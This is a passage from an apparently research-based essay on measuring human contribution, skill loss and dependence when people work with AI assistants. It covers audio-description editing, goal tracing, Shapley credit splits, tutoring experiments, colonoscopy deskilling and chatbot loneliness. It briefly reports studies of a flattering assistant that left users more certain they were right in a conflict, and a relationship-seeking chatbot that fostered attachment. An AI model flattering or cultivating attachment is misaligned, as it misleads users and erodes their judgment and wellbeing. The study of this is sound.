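Each term runs from 0, for completely changed, to 1, for unchanged. The text term combines similarity in characters (50%), meaning (40%) and style (10%). Suppose a describer keeps the words of a clip, moves it enough to lower the timing term to 0.6, and makes the video pause for it. Then R is 0.45 + 0.27 + 0 + 0.05, or 0.77, and the describer gets credit for 23% of the clip. Under edit distance, the describer would get no credit because the words are unchanged.

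For the whole description, the AI's share is

Σ(words × R) over surviving clips / total words in surviving, deleted and inserted clips

and the person's share is the rest. If a draft has two clips of 20 words, and the describer leaves one alone, deletes the other and adds a new clip of 10 words, the AI's share is 20/50, or 40%. The describer gets 60% for writing ten words, because deleting a clip earns as much as writing one of the same length.

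Do and colleagues tried the index with 30 beginners, who each described five short videos. They wrote one description from scratch, edited two weak AI drafts made with a minimal instruction, and edited two better ones from a system that followed professional guidelines. Over 112 editing sessions, the human share averaged 33% with the weak drafts and 7% with the better ones. Participants took 31 minutes on average to edit a weak draft and 14 to edit a better one, and they found the better drafts less demanding.

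The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the time people spent, compared with 0.68 for plain edit distance, so the added dimensions made little difference by that test. Time spent is also a doubtful standard, because much of the work on the weak drafts was cleanup. Participants deleted 664 clips from those drafts, 423 of them from a single neuroscience video, and most of the deleted clips repeated what a neighbouring clip already covered.

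Meanwhile, people missed things that mattered more. One cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both drafts left out. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included it. Five of the eight who had the better draft added it, but only one of the six who had the weak draft did. The groups are small, but the results suggest that someone can have a large measured share and still leave out what a viewer needs. In an origami video, a draft gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees instead of 90, and only one of 13 editors noticed. Correcting the angle replaces only two characters, so it barely raises the index, even though viewers need the right angle to fold the fish. Do and colleagues suggest calibrating the index against the judgments of blind and low-vision audiences, which would at least include the people the descriptions are for.

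### Tracing the goal

A user can type every word of a document whose main idea came from the assistant, or supply every idea and leave the typing to the assistant. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart by tracing goals. They describe a goal as an outcome, such as a finished loan application, plus requirements small enough to check one by one, such as "show sales month by month".

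Their system, CoTrace, uses language models to analyze the conversation. It first identifies the outcomes and splits each message into small actions, labelling each as shaping the goal or carrying it out. It then lists the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one. It classifies the influence of earlier actions on each requirement as direct, indirect or absent. Finally, it adds up the influence of each party's actions. When Kim and colleagues checked samples by hand, over 90% of the labels were right.

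One study applied CoTrace to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, from a public collection covering five chat services. Users did most of the work of shaping the goals. Models contributed 11% to 26% of the shaping, depending on the kind of task, and did nearly all of the work of carrying the goals out. The models' share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific. Models rarely set the overall outcome and much more often supplied detailed requirements, especially in technical work. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

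Indirect influence matters in the loan example. The owner saw a draft that spread sales evenly and asked for half of them to fall in November and December. The owner created that requirement, but the draft prompted it. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had created under the assistant's influence, and in 60% of them the user was reacting to something the assistant had produced. An evaluator who gave the owner all the credit would overlook that a wrong draft can be useful by reminding people of what they know.

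Users do not notice much of this on their own. Ten frequent AI users planned a trip with an assistant, rated who had contributed what, and then looked at CoTrace's analysis. After seeing it, they lowered their ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the finished plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, and ten people planning holidays are weak evidence for any general claim.

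### From a record to credit

Even an accurate record doesn't settle how much credit anyone deserves. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the same conversations between students and an AI. They found broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student's assignment 0 and the other left it at 100.

People also disagree with records of their own work. In *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants edited images, sometimes choosing the edits themselves and sometimes working from an AI's suggestions. Fourteen rated their contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Participants then saw a heat map of how much back-and-forth each area of the image had involved. It reminded them of steps they had forgotten, but often did not change whom they credited. Two areas could involve the same number of exchanges,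 but participants viewed their contribution differently if they had spent one set steering the AI back to an idea they already had and the other exploring the AI's ideas.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that the more important question is whether anyone can stand behind the result. Ye thinks a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper may submit an objection that a model suggested, provided the reviewer has assessed it and can defend it. A record of the conversation cannot establish that. Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgments that someone must be able to explain, endorse and correct. A bank reviewing a loan application, for example, could ask the business owner why sales are the same in February as in December. An owner who had checked the application would already have corrected the figure, while one who had not would be unable to answer.

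Ye also describes journalists who hide their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. If people get less credit when the AI's contribution is visible, they have a reason to do that part of the work in a tool that nobody logs. Measurements of contribution would then become less accurate as soon as they had consequences.

### Does the user's skill matter?

For an employer deciding whom to train, the division of one document is less useful than a comparison across many people and tasks. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, make this comparison with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to separate the ability of the person from the difficulty of the question. In its simplest form,

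P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a person and a question as the two competitors. Riedl and Weidmann's model is more elaborate, but its central step is to give each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI.

Suppose two people each have an ability of 0 when working alone, which gives them a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. With an assistant, one has an ability of 0.5 and the other 1.5, so their chances rise to 62% and 82%. A test taken without the assistant would not show this difference.

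Riedl and Weidmann analysed benchmark data from 667 people and found that the ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. On average, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. They call this gain synergy, but it is uplift, because it is measured against people working alone. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but not alone. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with how well the same person did this at different moments.

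That fits what went wrong with the loan. A user who stops to think about what the assistant doesn't know is more likely to mention Christmas. But people who are good at taking another's perspective may differ from others in many ways, such as how carefully they write, so comparing people doesn't show that a course in perspective-taking would improve anyone's results. An employer could test this by training a random half of its staff and comparing the two halves afterwards.

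### Splitting a score

When an evaluator has scores for the person alone, the assistant alone and the pair, there is a standard way to divide the joint score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, credit each with what it adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. With S for a score, and a score of zero if nobody does the work,

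user's share = ½ [S(user) + S(both) − S(assistant)]

assistant's share = ½ [S(assistant) + S(both) − S(user)]

In the earlier example, the user scores 40 alone, the assistant scores 60 alone and the pair scores 80. The user adds 40 by joining first and 20 by joining second, so the user's share is the average, 30, and the assistant's is the remaining 50. If the pair scored only 50, the user would still add 40 by joining first but would lower the score by 10 by joining second, so the user's share would be 15 and the assistant's 35. The table also includes the newer assistant from the same example.

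| User alone | Assistant alone | Together | User's share | Assistant's share | User's gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| 40 | 90 | 55 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 15 |

These shares of credit are a poor guide to how much the user benefits. In the second row, the assistant gets 35 points of credit for improving the user's score by 10. When the newer assistant replaces it, the user's result improves, but the user's share falls from 15 to 2.5. A company that judged its assistant by how much credit users got would reject the new version, even though it gives users better results.

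The split also gives little information about what the two did together. The joint score cancels out when one formula is subtracted from the other, so the gap between the shares always equals the gap between the solo scores. In the first two rows that gap is 20 points, however well or badly the pair worked together. The rule divides any gain or loss from working together equally, even if the whole gain came from one fact that the user remembered.

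Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose keeping the joint part separate. They work with information, meaning how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If we know something about the user's input and something about the assistant's, what they tell us about the outcome has four parts:

total = redundant + unique to user + unique to assistant + synergistic

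Redundant information is available from either party, and synergistic information only from the two together. Suppose the user's input alone gives 0.2 bits of information about whether a forecast will hold, the assistant's alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.7. These three figures are not enough to determine the four parts, so the analyst needs one more rule. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two individual figures, here 0.2. That leaves 0 unique to the user, 0.1 unique to the assistant and 0.4 synergistic.

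Most of the information in this example belongs to neither party alone, so an equal split would be a less accurate description. But the rule always sets the less informative party's unique part to zero, whatever that party knew. Riedl and Rosas point out that the rule does not suit every kind of data, and that no alternative is best for all purposes. The method also doesn't distinguish help from harm, because edits that reliably spoil the work are as informative about the outcome as edits that reliably improve it. So this method, too, describes how a result came about but doesn't measure how good it was for anyone.

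### When an agent does the whole task

An agent can take a two-sentence request, work through the files by itself and return a finished application. Measured in words, the user has contributed almost nothing. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that high scores on tests of paid digital work would mean people doing less by hand and delegating more, as programmers now do with coding agents, rather than AI being able to do whole jobs. If that is right, the user's contribution shifts to deciding what to ask for and judging the result.

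Kim and colleagues compared their chat conversations with records of real people working with agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents introduced a smaller share of the requirements than the chat assistants did: 5% against 33% in academic writing, 6% against 47% in data analysis, and 18% against 38% in planning. People who delegate to an agent therefore appear to keep more control of the goal than people who chat.

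The two sets of records came from different people and systems, however, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled simulation in which language models played both the user and the assistant. The two settings differed only in whether the assistant had to send a message before it used a tool. The assistant contributed to 43% of the requirements when it had to send a message first and 24% when it did not. In the second setting, its messages mostly reported what it had already done.

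Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but it seems at least as likely that agents make many of the same decisions silently. CoTrace works from goals that somebody makes explicit. If an agent spreads the shop's sales evenly over the year without saying so, it has settled the most important question in the application but may leave no requirement to count. In the simulation, the same models worked on the same tasks in both settings, so they presumably had about as much to decide whether or not they had to speak first.

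The evidence about checking is weaker. Neither counts of requirements nor edits show how often people interrupt an agent or whether they read its work before using it. An expert could spend an hour or two reviewing a sound document without changing anything, and text tracing would record no changes, just as it would for a user who approved the document unread.

The little evidence on how well people check is not very reassuring. Participants in the audio description study said that a good draft turned their job from writing into checking, but 12 of 13 let the wrong angle through. They were beginners, and professionals might have caught it. An evaluator could test this by putting a few known errors into an agent's documents, giving them to the people who would normally use them, and recording who opens the files, who stops the agent partway, and how many errors each person finds. It is fair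 to say that users of agents still choose the overall goal, but until someone runs this test on ordinary work, it is too early to say that they have taken on the job of checking the results.

### Is a larger contribution better?

Many people use an assistant because they don't want to do the work themselves. A measure that rewarded user contribution would penalize an assistant for doing what they asked. The audio description study supports this objection. The drafts that left people with a 7% share instead of 33% also cut their working time by more than half, and 23 of the 30 participants preferred working with AI text to starting from nothing. A company could also raise its users' contribution simply by supplying worse drafts.

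A larger contribution from the user does not reliably improve the work. Lepine and colleagues found that ratings were better where people had used more of ChatGPT's content. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the number of requirements a session produced did not correlate with the quality of the result. In an earlier experiment, consultants and managers made the strongest models' work worse when they edited it.

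The objection is convincing against setting any target for the user's total contribution, but less so against measuring particular contributions, because the user sometimes has information that the assistant cannot get elsewhere. In the loan application, that was one sentence about Christmas. To find such contributions, an evaluator can run the same request with and without a fact that only the user knows and compare the results. If the fact greatly improves the forecast, the assistant should have asked for it, even if the user wanted to do very little. If it changes nothing, the assistant was right not to ask.

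For some people, doing the work is part of the benefit. Someone writing a speech for a daughter's wedding may want help ordering the stories but not writing them. A student may need the practice more than the essay, since people can lose the skill of doing a task they hand over. The same person may want to write every word of the speech but leave a loan application entirely to the assistant. An evaluator could ask people before they start which parts they want to do themselves, then mark the assistant down for taking over those parts or handing back the others.

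## What can users do afterwards without the assistant?

Suppose the shop owner who keeps the books uses an assistant for every cash forecast for two years, then lets the subscription lapse. The next forecast takes a whole weekend and still contains mistakes. There are three possible explanations for this, although it looks as if the assistant has done some harm.

The owner may simply lack a useful tool, like a carpenter who works more slowly without a power saw but is no less skilled. Or the owner may once have forecast well and lost the skill through lack of practice, or may never have learned it. For example, if the shop began selling online during those two years, the assistant may have handled the online sales from the start. Unlike lacking a tool, lost skill and missed learning count as dependence, because the owner now needs the assistant for something that two years of doing the work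 by hand would have preserved or taught.

### Comparing two histories

A single test after the assistant is gone could give the same low score in all three cases. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework called Residual Human States for telling such cases apart. It separates what a person produces with AI from the state the person carries into the next task. That state can include skill, judgement, motivation, learned biases and the tendency to rely on AI. Nobody can measure all of it, but an exam or similar test gives evidence about one part.

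People also change without AI, because they practise, forget and get tired. The framework therefore compares a person's state with the state that a different history would have left. If A is a history with the assistant, B is the alternative, and τ is the time since the last use, then

residual effect (A, B; τ) = state at τ after A − state at τ after B

As with uplift, researchers can only estimate this as an average difference between groups, preferably randomly assigned. History B can also include AI, such as an assistant that gives hints instead of answers.

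Suppose a teacher randomly divides pupils into two groups for mathematics practice. The group with an assistant scores 75 on average, and the group without one scores 50. Both groups then take an exam without help. The group that practised with the assistant scores 45 on average, and the other group scores 50.

gain during practice = 75 − 50 = 25

residual effect on the exam = 45 − 50 = −5

The first group's average fell by 30 points once the pupils no longer had the assistant, but most of that drop is probably not harm. The other group scored 50 both times, which suggests that the two tests were about equally hard. If they were, 25 of the 30 points are help that the pupils no longer had, and only 5 are a difference in the pupils themselves.

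The 30-point gap still matters because a teacher who marked only the practice would badly overrate what these pupils can do alone, whether or not the assistant had made them worse. Anderson and Zaza, whose work Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, use the term "fluent dependence" for AI-assisted work that meets a standard although the person has not developed the ability it seems to show. They recommend pairing tasks with and without AI to detect it.

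Distinguishing lost skill from missed learning also takes a test at the start, because either could produce the residual effect of −5. If both groups began at 40, the pupils with the assistant gained 5 points and the others gained 10. If both began at 50, the pupils with the assistant lost 5 points and the others stayed the same.

The effect can also change over time, and the change may come from either group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with mistaken beliefs about psychology. Some talked with an AI that argued against their belief, and others chatted with an AI about something neutral. Right after the conversation, belief was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale in the corrected group than in the neutral group. Two months later the difference was 21 points. Of that 16-point drop, 6 points came from the corrected group, whose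 belief had partly recovered, and 10 came from the neutral group, whose belief had weakened without any correction. A fifth of the neutral group had dropped out by then, so the exact split is uncertain.

### Mathematics, writing and programming

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a real experiment much like the invented one. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics and then took an exam without AI. Some classes practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints and withhold direct answers, and a control group had no AI. GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the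 control group.

Students with GPT Base scored about 14 points out of 100 higher in practice than students without AI, and about 5 points lower in the exam. These differences look larger as percentages because students without AI earned only about 30% of the marks.

The exam loss is less certain than it first appeared. The researchers assigned whole classrooms, so the 2,848 student records come from only 44 independently assigned groups. Using methods designed for small and uneven numbers of groups, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues got the same estimate of about −5 points, but with a 95% confidence interval from −12.4 to 1.5, which includes zero. The estimate also shrinks to −2 points without an adjustment for differences between teachers. That adjustment is hard to make reliably because six of the 13 GPT Base classrooms had teachers with no class in another condition.

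This does not show that GPT Base was harmless, since a loss of 12 points fits the data about as well as a gain of 1.5. The result for GPT Tutor is more informative. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points, a gain that holds up under the stricter analysis, but its effect on the exam was probably between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 3. A school that looked only at practice grades would have expected a much larger gain on the exam. The exam came minutes after the practice and used matching problems, so it is weak evidence of what students remembered a month later.

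Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments and randomly assigned them as individuals, which avoided the problem of too few groups. In the largest experiment, people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then did three more alone. The assistant already had each solution, so people could get it by typing "answer?". People who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. After a similar session of reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

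Lost skill is unlikely to explain the gap, because adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes. People without AI had more practice, which may account for part of the difference. Liu and colleagues also think that instant answers make people less willing to persist. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final questions, against 1% for the others, though in the largest experiment the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. Pay in the fraction experiments did not depend on getting answers right, so an evaluator could repeat the test with a payment for each correct answer. If the gap closed, the earlier drop was mostly due to reduced effort. Reduced effort is a fourth explanation, in addition to the three that could apply to the shop owner.

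*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant can also make people better at a task they later do alone. In the study, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool did better than those who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations, and the advantage was just as large the next day (0.41). They had also typed about a quarter as much during practice and reported less effort. Most of the people the researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

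The comparison slightly favours the AI. By the next day, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised at all, and the main score measured how well letters followed the same five principles that the tool applied. Practice with AI still had a small but real advantage when independent raters picked which of two applicants to interview: they chose people who had practised with AI 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time. In another experiment, practice with AI improved the score for writing quality slightly more than feedback from professional editors did, but the interview choices did not differ.

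In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning on the job with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half had an assistant that could write the complete solution. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. On average, the assistant did not save significant time either, though four of the 26 people without it failed to finish.

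Since none of these programmers knew Trio beforehand, the gap must reflect missed learning. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. Programmers would also need that skill to check an assistant's work.

In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A test of unaided work that only asks people not to use AI may therefore have AI users in both groups.

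### Full answers, hints and feedback

An assistant can finish the work, give a hint or comment on an attempt. These kinds of help may leave people with different skills, even when the underlying model is the same. Shen and Tamkin drew on the recordings to identify six ways the programmers used their assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
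|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without an assistant. The two who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it scored highest, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion. People who kept asking it to fix their code scored lowest and were the slowest. All the groups were tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the scores may reflect how curious or confident they already were.

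Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with more people. In their largest experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, so ability is a less likely explanation for the gap, but these participants too had chosen how to use the assistant.

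Bastani and colleagues did assign the kind of help, but the evidence that it made a difference is weaker than the summary figures suggest. Students with GPT Tutor scored 5 points higher on the exam than students with GPT Base, but the stricter analysis gives an interval from −2 to 12, which includes zero. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or an AI tutor without that restriction. As the title indicates, the tutoring improved learning and did not displace reading.

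The writing experiments do not fit easily with the simple rule that people learn from hints but not from answers. Lira and colleagues' tool rewrote the whole letter. In another of their experiments, people who only looked at an AI-revised letter, without further practice, improved as much as people who practised with the tool. A person can study a finished letter to see how to apply the principles to any letter, whereas the answer to one subtraction of fractions shows very little about how to do the next. A full answer may therefore teach well when it also works as an example, but nobody has yet tested this by giving the same people both kinds of answer in both kinds of task.

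Higher scores after feedback don't necessarily show that users learned more. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study in which Cabitza and Vicente gave medical students AI advice on simulated diagnoses. Some students were also told after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Later, without AI, those students were right on 56% of the cases that depended on an unstated rule, compared with 48% for students who had received only advice. But the correct answer to every one of those cases was "positive", so students who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. The students given feedback did slightly worse on the remaining cases, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same.

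People can also learn an assistant's mistakes. In a study by Vicente and colleagues, 86 medical students practised diagnosis, some with an AI that was usually right but always wrong about one type of case. When all the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI got 26% of these cases wrong, compared with 1% for the others. The AI group made slightly fewer mistakes on other cases, so an average over all cases would have hidden much of the harm. An unaided test should therefore include the kinds of case the assistant tends to get wrong.

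### Losing a skill that people already have

The experiments so far mostly concern missed learning or a short-term loss of effort. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to follow people who were already skilled. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen, taking over part of a skilled job much as a chat assistant does.

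*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before the centres introduced AI. The rate was 22.4% in the three months after, when the doctors were using AI for some other patients. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period.

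The outcome matters to patients, but the study compares the doctors with their own earlier results, not with similar doctors who never received the software, so a change in the kinds of patients or in the season could also have lowered the rate.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

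Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it. Doctors who expect the software to point things out may look around the screen less, as an earlier study of eye movements found. If so, the drop comes from a habit that goes away after the software is removed, not from a lasting loss of skill. The studies may also differ because the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied much on the software, since they gained nothing from it while they had it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase.

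Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, so a drop as large as the Polish one would be surprising, although the studies counted different things. The Polish design is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI only on some days, whether or not the effect is permanent.

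### Emotional dependence

A person can also come to need an assistant for company or comfort. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (March 2025), Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

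People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The kind of conversation mattered less. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but tended to be less dependent. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

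The researchers chose the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may well talk to a chatbot for longer, so the link between daily use and loneliness doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can compare voice with text but can't show whether four weeks of either left people worse off than four weeks without a chatbot.

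Later experiments varied the chatbot's manner more directly. Kirk and colleagues, also in 2025, randomly assigned people to versions of a model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They found signs of lasting attachment, but no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. In the same year, Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet trusted that assistant more and were keener to use it again. Wanting to use an assistant again is reliance, but to establish dependence, researchers would have to test whether people handled their next quarrel worse without it.

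There is no exam for that, but a study could come close by asking a random half of a group of regular users to go without the chatbot for a few weeks, and recording how lonely they felt, whom they called, and how they coped with a bad day. As with the pupils, an immediate drop in mood might only mean that they had lost something pleasant. The researchers would also need a comparison group of people who had never used the chatbot, and could not ethically take it away from someone who was relying on it in a crisis.

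### Is the unaided skill worth keeping?

All these tests take the assistant away, and some philosophers and psychologists would object to that. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can become part of a person's thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When Otto looks up the address of a museum, they argue, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing someone else after removing part of their memory.

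Psychologists call the use of notes, calculators and similar aids cognitive offloading. It often helps people perform better, and few adults regret being slow at long division without a calculator. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues accept this and do not treat unaided performance as the better measure in general.

The invented mathematics scores show how strong the objection can be. Suppose a pupil who used the assistant in practice will have it for a share a of future problems, and scores 75 with it and 45 without it. The pupil's average is

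75a + 45(1 − a)

This exceeds 50, the score of someone who never uses an assistant, whenever a is more than one sixth. So a pupil with an assistant for even a fifth of future problems scores higher overall, despite the residual loss. But the calculation leaves out a better plan, which is to practise alone first and use the assistant later. It also counts all problems equally, although the few that come up without the assistant may be the important ones.

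Unlike an assistant, Otto's notebook is always with him, nobody else changes it, and he can trust it without checking. A provider can alter or withdraw an assistant, and checking its answers takes some of the skill that the user has handed over. Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that people who never master fractions will struggle with algebra.

It makes sense to test the part of the skill that the person will still need. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use the term "governable dependence" for dependence that people can observe, that suits their role, and that leaves them with the abilities the role still requires. The shop owner may never again need to build a forecast from scratch, but does need to notice when one predicts the same sales for February as for December. A good test would therefore be to give the owner a forecast with that mistake. Shen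 and Tamkin used the same reasoning in their quiz. They asked programmers to read code and find errors, but not to write code, partly because an assistant or a web search can easily correct small slips.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, and uses to train its Claude models, leaves it largely to users to decide which skills they should keep. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and the assistant can just supply it. The assistant should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone comes to it for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

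This is a better criterion than a fixed target for unaided skill, because it allows a student and a busy shop owner to want different things from the same assistant. It also agrees with the service researchers' view that the beneficiary determines value. The phrase "on reflection" makes the criterion hard to apply, because an assistant sees only the user's request and most people never do the reflecting.

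People are also poor judges of how an assistant has affected their abilities. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI in Bastani and colleagues' experiment were too optimistic about their learning. In Lira and colleagues' main experiment, people who practised with AI learned more than the others but thought they had learned about the same. The programmers judged their learning more accurately, since those without the assistant reported learning more and had done so. When users are wrong about how an assistant has affected them, their approval is weak evidence that their reliance on it is acceptable.

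An evaluator could test the criterion by showing students how using an assistant affected their own results. Before a course begins, the evaluator asks students which abilities they want to have without help by the end. The students then use an assistant for half of the topics, chosen at random for each student, and work alone on the rest. Afterwards, they take an exam on all the topics without the assistant, and each student sees how the two halves compare. One student might learn that the assistant saved six hours but lowered their exam score by 5 points. The evaluator then asks whether the student would use it in the same way again.

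To measure how much the comparison changes students' views, the evaluator would show it to a random half of them before asking whether they endorse their reliance on the assistant. If 90% of those who have not seen it say yes but only 60% of those who have, about a third of the endorsements depended on not having seen it. Offering all the students a real choice between full answers and hints for the next course would show whether they meant what they said. Each student's comparison will be noisy because it covers only a few topics, so the evaluator should show the group average beside it. If using an assistant on one topic makes people less persistent on the others, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest it might, the comparison will understate the harm.

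Relying on an assistant may also change what users value, and so how they judge that reliance. A student who has not written without help for three years may no longer see the point of being able to, and would sincerely endorse relying on the assistant. The evaluator therefore asks about goals at both the start and the end. If the answers differ, the student may have reasonably decided that the skill was not worth the trouble, or the change may be a sign of the disempowerment that other researchers look for in chat logs. The student's reasons would help the evaluator tell which, as would the answers of students who spent the same period without an assistant.

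The criterion also covers only the person who relies on the assistant. A doctor might reasonably accept being worse at unaided detection in exchange for easier working days, but patients who come in when the software is down are then more likely to have a condition missed. A hospital would have to set a minimum standard for unaided detection, whatever its doctors endorse.

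## Who judges the value, and how much do circumstances change it?

Vargo and Lusch treat the beneficiary as the judge of value. A shop owner, for example, may reasonably care more about a free weekend than about improving a skill. But much of what users say about an assistant is a factual claim rather than a preference. A user who says "It saved me two hours" has to guess how long the job would have taken without the assistant, because they did it only once.

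Official statistics now include such guesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a survey in which about 55% of American workers said they had used AI on the job. Those who had used it in the past week estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, and 31% said one to two. These estimates may not closely match the time actually saved. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found no consistent relationship between the time workers said they saved and how much they edited the assistant's work, even though having to redo much of it should reduce the time saved.

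### Developers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared such guesses with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

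Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after another developer's review. METR paid them $150 an hour. Because they listed the jobs before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive with AI just by splitting the work into more pieces.

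The researchers wanted the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages gave an increase of 34%. But by the developers' own forecasts, the jobs with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers fitted an equation that takes difficulty into account:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

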